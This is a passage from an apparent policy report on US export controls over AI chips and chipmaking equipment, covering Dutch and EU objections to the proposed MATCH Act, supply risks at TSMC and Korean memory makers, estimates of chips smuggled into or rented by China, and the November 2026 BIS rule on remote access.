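In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's extraterritorial reach "unacceptable". A spokesperson said that each country is responsible for its own security policy and export controls, and that partners should not override one another's, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, complained of a double standard, since the United States still allowed some advanced AI chips to go to China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper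 Global Times that draws on Dutch and American news agencies, quotes him as saying, "That doesn't add up." The Dutch government does not object to controls as such, but prefers to decide case by case which sales to refuse.

Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

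European trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that allies must coordinate their controls and not impose them on one another. tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that Nicolas Forissier, his French counterpart in the talks, promised that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which retells a Politico report, says Šefčovič privately asked ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington.

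The Dutch have been lobbying both the White House and Congress about the bill. The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor, refused to consider changes for the sake of European industry. An industry representative told Politico that Europe had started lobbying late. Sjoerdsma's best remaining opening may be that enforcement is up to the administration, a point he made after the Brussels meeting.

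CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026) reports that a trade expert consulted by Reuters suggested the EU could use its Blocking Statute. The EU adopted this law in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The EU last activated it in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Large European companies left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth far more to them. ASML would face a similar choice, and it depends on American light sources as well as American customers.

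Japan's position is harder to establish, because the public resistance has come mainly from The Hague and Brussels. Japan would need to change less to meet the bill's terms on lithography, since it already licenses all immersion machines. It would need to change much more on servicing, components for Chinese toolmakers and ordinary equipment for named Chinese firms, none of which it controls as the United States does. Tokyo Electron would lose the business it has been winning from American competitors.

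### Does the threat work?

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that compelling allies closes the gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers would no longer give up sales to foreign rivals. Every supplier would share the cost, and no government would have to explain to its industry why it went first.

The deadline also makes the threat more believable. If the United States extended its controls to ASML, the Netherlands would lose only a little more than it would by complying, so the threat works only if the United States is very likely to carry it out. Suppose the Dutch would lose 3 units of income by matching the American controls, and the same 3 plus the equivalent of 1 more, for their lost licensing power, if Washington imposed them. If Washington carries out the threat with probability *q*, the Dutch lose 4*q* on average by refusing, so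 they do better to comply only if *q* is above 0.75. A statute with a fixed date could raise *q* above that level, while a president who could quietly drop the matter might never do so. A Dutch request for non-enforcement makes sense as an attempt to bring *q* back down.

ASML's 1980i is the best evidence that compelling an ally can work. Eleven months after the United States restricted it, the Dutch government took over the control. But that case involved two older models and a limited set of Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act would cover almost all of ASML's immersion sales to China and much of its servicing, and the Dutch government has opposed it far more openly.

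Critics reply that foreign companies will remove American parts to escape American law. European satellite makers did something like this after 1999, when the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules. Within a decade Thales Alenia Space was selling satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, some of which were launched on Chinese rockets.

The MATCH Act leaves toolmakers much less room to escape US controls by removing American content. All three texts cover any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, so a machine would still be covered if its maker cut that content from 20% to 5%. A company that removed all of it would still have to show that no chip in the machine came from a factory that uses American tools. ASML would have to replace the light sources it makes in San Diego and find chips made without American tools, which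 hardly any factory in the world could produce. It could not do this by 2031 at a reasonable cost.

Smaller suppliers, such as European makers of valves or optics, can avoid American inputs more easily, and a company designing a new tool can leave them out from the start. Customers may ask their suppliers to do this, even if American law would still cover the finished machine, because they cannot be sure how Washington will use its powers next. That would gradually weaken American control, beginning with components that Chinese toolmakers can also use.

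The other serious objection, which Dassen has raised, is that controls on ASML help its Chinese competitors. Losing China would also shrink the revenue that pays for research at Western toolmakers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. Chinese policy since 2022 supports his view of Beijing's intentions. But whatever Beijing intends, Chinese toolmakers would improve faster with the whole home market to themselves.

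### Can compelled compliance last?

ASML would almost certainly obey American law. European companies shipped despite American penalties in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but ASML has more to lose than they did, and the Dutch government has talked about softening the law's effects, not about ordering ASML to defy it. American law could probably remain effective through 2031 for the machines ASML sells today, if Washington wants it to. The House texts would expire at almost exactly that time.

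The Dutch government's help is harder to compel. The United States can read ASML's accounts, but it relies on Dutch customs and intelligence services to notice a small supplier shipping parts through a third country or a former ASML engineer repairing scanners in Shanghai. A Dutch prosecutor would have less reason to pursue a company that broke only an American rule than Japan had to punish Toshiba Machine. At most, the threat can push the Dutch government to adopt the control itself, as it did with the 1980i, and that requires Washington to leave it enough authority to make adopting the control worthwhile.

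The threat also depends on Washington sticking to its policy. The statute would require the president to impose the controls, but under a licence system officials would still decide each application. If they forced the Dutch to refuse servicing in China and then approved it as part of a trade deal, Dutch companies would have lost business for nothing.

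## How secure is control over Taiwanese chips and Korean memory?

The United States can apply its export licensing to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix even more easily than to ASML, because all three use American machines throughout their factories. Those machines are enough to bring advanced processors from Taiwan and HBM from South Korea under the foreign direct product rule, so the US government can forbid a sale without asking Taiwan or South Korea. But a licence requirement fails if a foundry misidentifies its customer, and it cannot protect a factory from a blockade or a missile. South Korean companies also own large plants in China, where they have to obey the Chinese government as well.

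### Full order books

Competitive AI processors need manufacturing processes of 7 nanometres or finer. These processes brought in 77% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Customers have few alternatives. Samsung offers similar processes, but Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* says it still has to improve its 2-nanometre yields to win advanced business. A newcomer could not catch up quickly. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors in July that developing a new process, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years.

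Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's monthly capacity targets at 165,000 wafers for 3-nanometre chips and 125,000 for CoWoS, its method of packaging processors with memory. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it.

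HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer must thin a dozen or so memory dies, stack them and join them with thousands of tiny vertical connections, and one bad die can spoil the whole stack. SK hynix still leads the three makers, but its share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Losing control of Samsung's HBM exports could therefore do more damage than before.

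For now, turning down Chinese orders costs these companies little. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, and worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier. But the shortage also makes Chinese memory more attractive to Western buyers. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*.

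### Taiwan's own rules

Taiwanese companies need a permit to export goods on the government's strategic technology list. According to CSIS, none of the allies restricts advanced chip exports to all of China, with the partial exception of Taiwan. On 10 June 2025 Taiwan's trade administration added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). Exporters now need a permit to ship controlled goods to either company.

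TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that Taiwanese technology firms expected the listing to have little immediate effect because they had already pulled back from the two companies. American law has restricted TSMC's supply to Huawei since 2020. The listing matters more for smaller suppliers of chemicals, parts and construction services, some of which may use no American technology. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping build Huawei-linked chip plants. Taiwanese officials can now act against sales of controlled goods to listed buyers under their own law, much as Japan could punish Toshiba Machine for breaking a Japanese rule.

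Taiwan also restricts the transfer of technical knowledge. Since 2022 its National Security Act has set a prison term of up to 12 years for passing core technologies to foreign powers, and the government's list of such technologies includes chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and smaller.

### The dies that reached Huawei

A list of forbidden buyers does little to stop a buyer who orders through another company. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses chips, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) says TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. TSMC had been making a matching die for Sophgo with a 7-nanometre process.

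Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei and said it had given TSMC evidence, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The US still put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had already ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

Estimates of the leak's size run from two to three million dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million for Huawei. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that nearly three million matched the Sophgo design. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee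 that its chips don't end up in China* (2025) puts that at roughly a year of Huawei's needs. On paper, each 910C has about four-fifths of the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, so the leak was equivalent to up to 800,000 H100s.

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use the dies. Each 910C accelerator takes eight stacks, so a million would need eight million. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM and China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The United States did not restrict those sales until December.

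TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, but the Commerce Department had taken no official action by April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million. A fine of that size would equal a little over two days of TSMC's revenue, which was about $440 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. Losing access to American tools would be a far greater punishment, but Washington could hardly impose it without cutting off Nvidia's chip supply.

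Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that logic chips made at 16 nanometres or finer are restricted AI chips, unless a trusted party confirms that they are not. An approved packaging company could do this by confirming that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. 이 reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) that the November 2026 rule sharply narrowed this exemption, because Chinese companies could place orders through shell companies in other countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may lose business as a result. Checks on the chip should catch more intermediaries than checks on the customer's name, although they still depend on honest packaging companies. TSMC warns that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up.

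### Korean memory under American law

The December 2024 rule restricts HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can move each second divided by its area. A stack that exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. BIS set this threshold low enough to cover all the HBM in production at the time. HBM3E, the generation that earned most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, moves about 1,200 gigabytes per second from a stack of about 120 square millimetres, so its density is around 10.

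In early 2025 CSIS found no South Korean export controls on advanced chips that applied to China as a whole, though Seoul has some legal power to restrict sales to particular buyers. American law is therefore the main barrier to sales of Korean HBM to China. Both Korean HBM makers have strong reasons to obey American law, because they sell heavily to American customers and use American tools.

Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China complicate control over Korean memory. Samsung makes NAND flash, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes it in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel for $9 billion, and makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. In 2021 Wuxi produced about half of SK hynix's DRAM and 15% of the world's supply, according to The Straits Times' *US-China tech war clouds SK Hynix's plans for big chip plant*. HBM is made in South Korea, but trouble at the Chinese plants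 would hurt the companies that make it.

Washington at first exempted the foreign-owned plants in China from its equipment controls, and later gave Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC standing permission to import American tools without a licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department withdrew these permissions in August 2025, effective at the end of the year. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that the department then approved shipments to the plants for 2026. The new licences last a year and cover set quantities of particular equipment, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *路透：美国对华出口限制令SK海力士纽约建厂计划受阻*. The department said in 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades or expansion.

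One response has been to invest in China sooner. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that the two companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, while access to Western tools becomes less predictable.

The annual licences have also become part of a larger negotiation. SK hynix wants American tools to fill empty clean rooms in Dalian, and argues that this would not count as expansion because it built the rooms in 2023. Its American unit, Solidigm, plans to use the extra revenue to help pay for two plants in New York State that would cost about $45 billion. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, still opposed additional capacity at a meeting in late October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The two sides had not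 yet settled the 2027 maintenance licence either. SK hynix needs Washington's permission to keep its Chinese plants running, but because Washington wants its investment, the company can use a promise of American factories to argue for looser controls.

Beijing also has leverage over these plants, because it could investigate them, delay permits or direct Chinese customers elsewhere. South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* recounts that in 2023, while China was reviewing Micron's products, Washington asked Seoul to stop Korean companies from taking Micron's Chinese sales if Beijing banned those products. SK hynix would have risked Chinese retaliation against its Wuxi plant if it complied, and losing the American tools the plant needed if it refused. Closing the plant would also hurt China, because its electronics makers use the memory made there.

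After the Dalian dispute became public, the state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, recognises Beijing's interest in dividing the allies but argues that Washington has given too little weight to Korean commercial interests. The dispute so far concerns NAND, not HBM. It gives Seoul little reason to defy the HBM controls, but it makes Korean companies less willing to support new ones.

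### If Taiwan's factories stopped

A blockade could stop TSMC's production without damaging its factories. In *Lights Out?* (2025), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade. They found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with natural gas lasting about ten days if no ships arrived and coal about seven weeks. Gas produces nearly half of the island's electricity. The government could ration power in favour of chip factories, but the factories also need imported chemicals, spare parts and a way to ship their chips.

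Data centres elsewhere would keep running, so neither side would lose the compute it already had. The supply of new chips would shrink, and the United States would lose the most because TSMC makes nearly all of its AI accelerators. Chinese companies would lose the TSMC-made chips they smuggle, rent or buy under licence, but they could still order from SMIC. The disruption would also affect Korean HBM, because SK hynix uses a TSMC die at the base of its newest stacks.

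A rough calculation shows how this could erode the American lead. In the earlier example, the United States has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while China has 10 units. The calculation assumes that after losing Taiwan, the United States can add only 10 units a year. If Chinese factories doubled China's stock every year, the American lead would shrink to two years about three and a half years after the loss, meaning that China would then have as much compute as the United States had two years earlier. If China's stock grew 50% a year, this would take more than six years. If surviving factories let the United States add 30 units a year instead of 10, a China that doubled its stock annually would reach that point only half a year later. Annual doubling is a generous assumption in wartime, because the coalition would probably stop all sales of tools and materials, and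 China's own ports and power supply might suffer.

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. They assumed a permanent loss of the whole industry, including its older chips. The estimate is probably too optimistic today, since Taiwan's advanced output has grown greatly and every new factory would compete for the same tools and engineers.

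A conflict over Taiwan would probably hurt China's economy more than America's. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cut Chinese output by 16.7% in the first year and American output by 6.7%. A blockade without a war would cut them by 8.9% and 3.3%. The war scenario assumes that America joins the fighting, Taiwan's chip exports stop, and China's trade with the United States and its allies collapses. Much of China's loss comes from that collapse in trade, so the figures are little help in judging which side would have more AI chips.

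### What deterrence protects

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by the same three authors, tested an invasion of Taiwan in 24 war games. In most of them, Taiwan, the United States and Japan kept the island from falling. That outcome depended on immediate American intervention and the use of bases in Japan. The defenders still lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

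American forces can therefore protect the chip supply only by preventing a war. Even a successful defence of Taiwan might leave its factories without power, staff or working machines. The United States also has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea but not with Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales but leaves open whether the United States would intervene.

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry discourages an attack, because China needs Taiwanese chips and other countries need them enough to help defend the island. This idea has been known as the silicon shield since the journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book. Export controls weaken the first reason. A country that cannot legally buy the best AI chips loses less when they disappear, and it may even gain if a rival depended on them more. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest*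 (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The controls weaken that threat too, because they already deny China the plants' most advanced AI chips.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependent countries are most dangerous when they expect to lose access to trade. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 after the United States cut off their oil. But an invasion would destroy much more of a chip factory's value than an oil well's. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." The factories depend on foreign software, materials and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines there.

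Capturing TSMC is thus a poor motive for war, while depriving America of TSMC's chips is a more plausible one. But Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a war would do immense damage to China's economy. The controls probably slightly reduce what China would lose by attacking, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether chips matter much to its decision.

### Factories outside Taiwan

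TSMC has begun to build a partial substitute abroad. The table shows its main foreign projects as of mid-2026.

| Site | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4 nm | Output rising, already contributing to profit |
| Arizona, second plant | 3 nm | Tools due in late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third plant | 2 nm and finer | Tools due from September 2027 |
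| Arizona, fourth plant | 2 nm and finer | Site preparation |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first plant | Older processes, including image sensors | Producing since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second plant | 3 nm | Under construction |
| Dresden, Germany | Automotive and industrial chips | Under construction |

The Arizona dates come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and from company remarks on SemiWiki. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably mean four or more additional plants but gave no schedule. TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan, so its output at home will keep growing too.

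If Taiwan stopped producing chips at the end of 2026, TSMC's first Arizona plant would be its only one still making advanced processors. Its chips have generally had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so losing the packaging lines there could leave finished wafers that can't be packaged. Packaging companies in South Korea and the United States could take some of the work, but they have little spare capacity. TSMC's first Kumamoto plant and its Dresden plant would help carmakers but add almost nothing to the supply of AI chips.

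The position should be much better by the early 2030s. Wei said in April 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and finer. A 2024 forecast by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put 28% of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in the United States in 2032, 47% in Taiwan, 9% in South Korea, 6% in Europe and 5% in Japan. The forecast assumed that companies would finish their announced projects on time, and it predates TSMC's latest promises. On those figures, about half of the world's advanced capacity would remain if Taiwan were lost, but the remaining plants would be cut off from TSMC's main research centre, which develops the next generation.

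TSMC can afford to move production abroad. It expects foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by 2–4 percentage points over the next several years, from about 67%. Taiwanese policy may limit the move more than cost does. Officials said in late 2025 that they would let TSMC take abroad only processes at least two generations behind its best at home. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next major process, A14, in 2028. The 2-nanometre process would then be two generations behind only if officials counted A16, an intermediate version, as a generation. They have a strategic reason not to count it, since every advanced plant in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose by leaving Taiwan to defend itself.

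## How does computing power still reach China?

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors, so the coalition controls their production, but it has much less control over where they end up. Apart from the sales that Washington licenses, Chinese companies use restricted American chips in two ways. Smugglers bring some into China, in breach of American law. Chinese companies rent many more in data centres abroad, and until 19 November 2026 most people in the industry regarded that as legal.

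Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure ignores memory and software, which also determine how useful a chip is.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all China's AI compute.

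Epoch's published figure for chips smuggled into China combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch added up the chips reported missing outside China in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the reported sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

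Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. If half of the 300,000 alleged chips reached China, those 150,000 could be 80% of all smuggled chips, for a total of about 190,000, or 10%, for a total of 1.5 million. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable to chip smuggling.

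CNAS and the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria made somewhat lower estimates than Epoch. Their ranges overlap with Epoch's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch and Zakaria both borrowed from the CNAS model.

Two known cases account for about nine-tenths of the diverted chips in Epoch's list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth arrived. Prosecutors had not yet proved the charges when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

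Chinese procurement records give some idea of who buys restricted chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists purchases of restricted American hardware by universities and research institutes in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities between July 2025 and January 2026. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese army bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. Such records are good evidence of who wanted the chips, but not of how the chips entered the country.

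Smuggling seems to have become harder, or at least more expensive. Epoch found resale prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The Financial Times found that a server rack with Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, has since sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Growing demand could explain part of that increase. A margin of over $2 million a rack also gives smugglers more reason to take risks.

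### The Megaspeed case

The other large case in Epoch's list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. They could also have been in storage or in transit to another site, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China. If none did, the known total would fall by about two-fifths.

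Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up at a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China.

The case became a political scandal in October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her, then acknowledged an affair. China denies the spying allegation, and Reuters could not verify it. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Global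 Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

At the December hearing, Jensen Huang admitted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he also acknowledged Megaspeed may have been smuggling in 2025. Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, after some Megaspeed staff tried to keep Nvidia's representatives from examining their systems.

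Five months after that ban, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. He later testified that he learned of the ban only "sometime later" and could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. It is therefore unclear whether he knew of the ban when he gave the interview.

The American government's slowness is better documented than the smuggling. The New York Times found that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. According to *Jensen Huang begins with ignorance and ends with arrogance*,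 an opinion column in The Business Times, Huang's answers to Warren suggested that federal investigators had interviewed neither him nor his team about smuggling.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies get access to advanced chips through foreign cloud providers and data centres. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. It also reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 more. Tencent has another deal, with the American company Oracle, for 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* (Jacobs) cites a Financial Times finding that the two companies have trained their newest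 models in Singapore and Malaysia. Japan is a member of the coalition, so this access does not come only from countries outside it.

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, she took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted the chips that are not for rent or that American AI laboratories already use. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory be renting. For the lower limit, she added up the rentals that journalists had reported, which came to about 670,000. She thinks the true number is probably close to the lower limit.

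The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh cites these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying numbers as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The 2026 share is therefore about 22%, slightly less than a quarter.

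| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Zakaria | Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| King | Rented, May 2026 | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
| Institute for Progress | Rented, 2026 | 1 million | Not given |

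In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share of China's computing power at about a fifth. Counting only compute that can train the most advanced models, the share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The share is higher because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips working together, and rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

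These amounts could decide whether the controls meet the two-year standard. In the earlier example, America has 100 units of compute and China owns 10. By the Institute for Progress's figures, renting adds about 28% to what China gets by other means, which would raise its 10 units to almost 13. That exceeds the limit of 11 that applies if the American stock triples every year, but is well within the limit of 25 that applies if it doubles. The institute estimates a larger American advantage in training compute than the example assumes, about 16 to 1, which would leave more room.

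Chinese laboratories that reportedly trained their models on Blackwell chips could have used smuggled chips or rented ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all trained models on Blackwells. ChinaTalk describes his evidence as a Blackwell "fingerprint" in six models. The White House has separately said that Moonshot used Blackwells at a facility in Thailand. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

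DePue's finding is one researcher's inference. Even if it is correct, it does not prove that anyone broke the law, because the laboratories could have rented the chips. DeepSeek's case would be the most suspicious of the four. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still trained its models inside China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. Nobody could legally have sold it Blackwells there, but it may have started renting chips since then.

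### The rule of November 2026

The new BIS rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This is the measure, speed multiplied by bits, that BIS also uses for single chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

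1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) implies the same ratio by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the commonly quoted figure of 750 chips is about right.

That threshold is low. Epoch counts a B200, a Blackwell chip, as about two and a half H100s, so about 300 B200s would reach it. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia was more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese order was about 50 times. Separate sites count as one if they pool their computing power, so Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected clusters below the threshold to rent a million H100-equivalents.

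Under the rule, an exporter must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them (National Law Review, 2026). If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies.

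Chips already installed can also need a licence if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

BIS also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country, with an exception for deals among pre-approved companies. American cloud companies can keep building in Southeast Asia under the exemption, but they still need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer such as Tencent.

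Another exemption covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The operator has to file a report with BIS to use the exemption.

The rule has also made some past rentals legally doubtful. In its preamble, BIS says that an older control has always required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that read the control more narrowly should now report themselves. Many had good reason to read it narrowly, because BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, which would keep most of them below the limit.

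### What the rule leaves open

A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, because BIS regulates exports and a chip sold to an American data centre has not left the country. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals by treating remote use as an export. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not acted on it. The defence-bill package also contains provisions on remote access. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred data centres outside the United States because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor activity on American soil, so closing off access to data centres abroad could push some of these companies to American ones.

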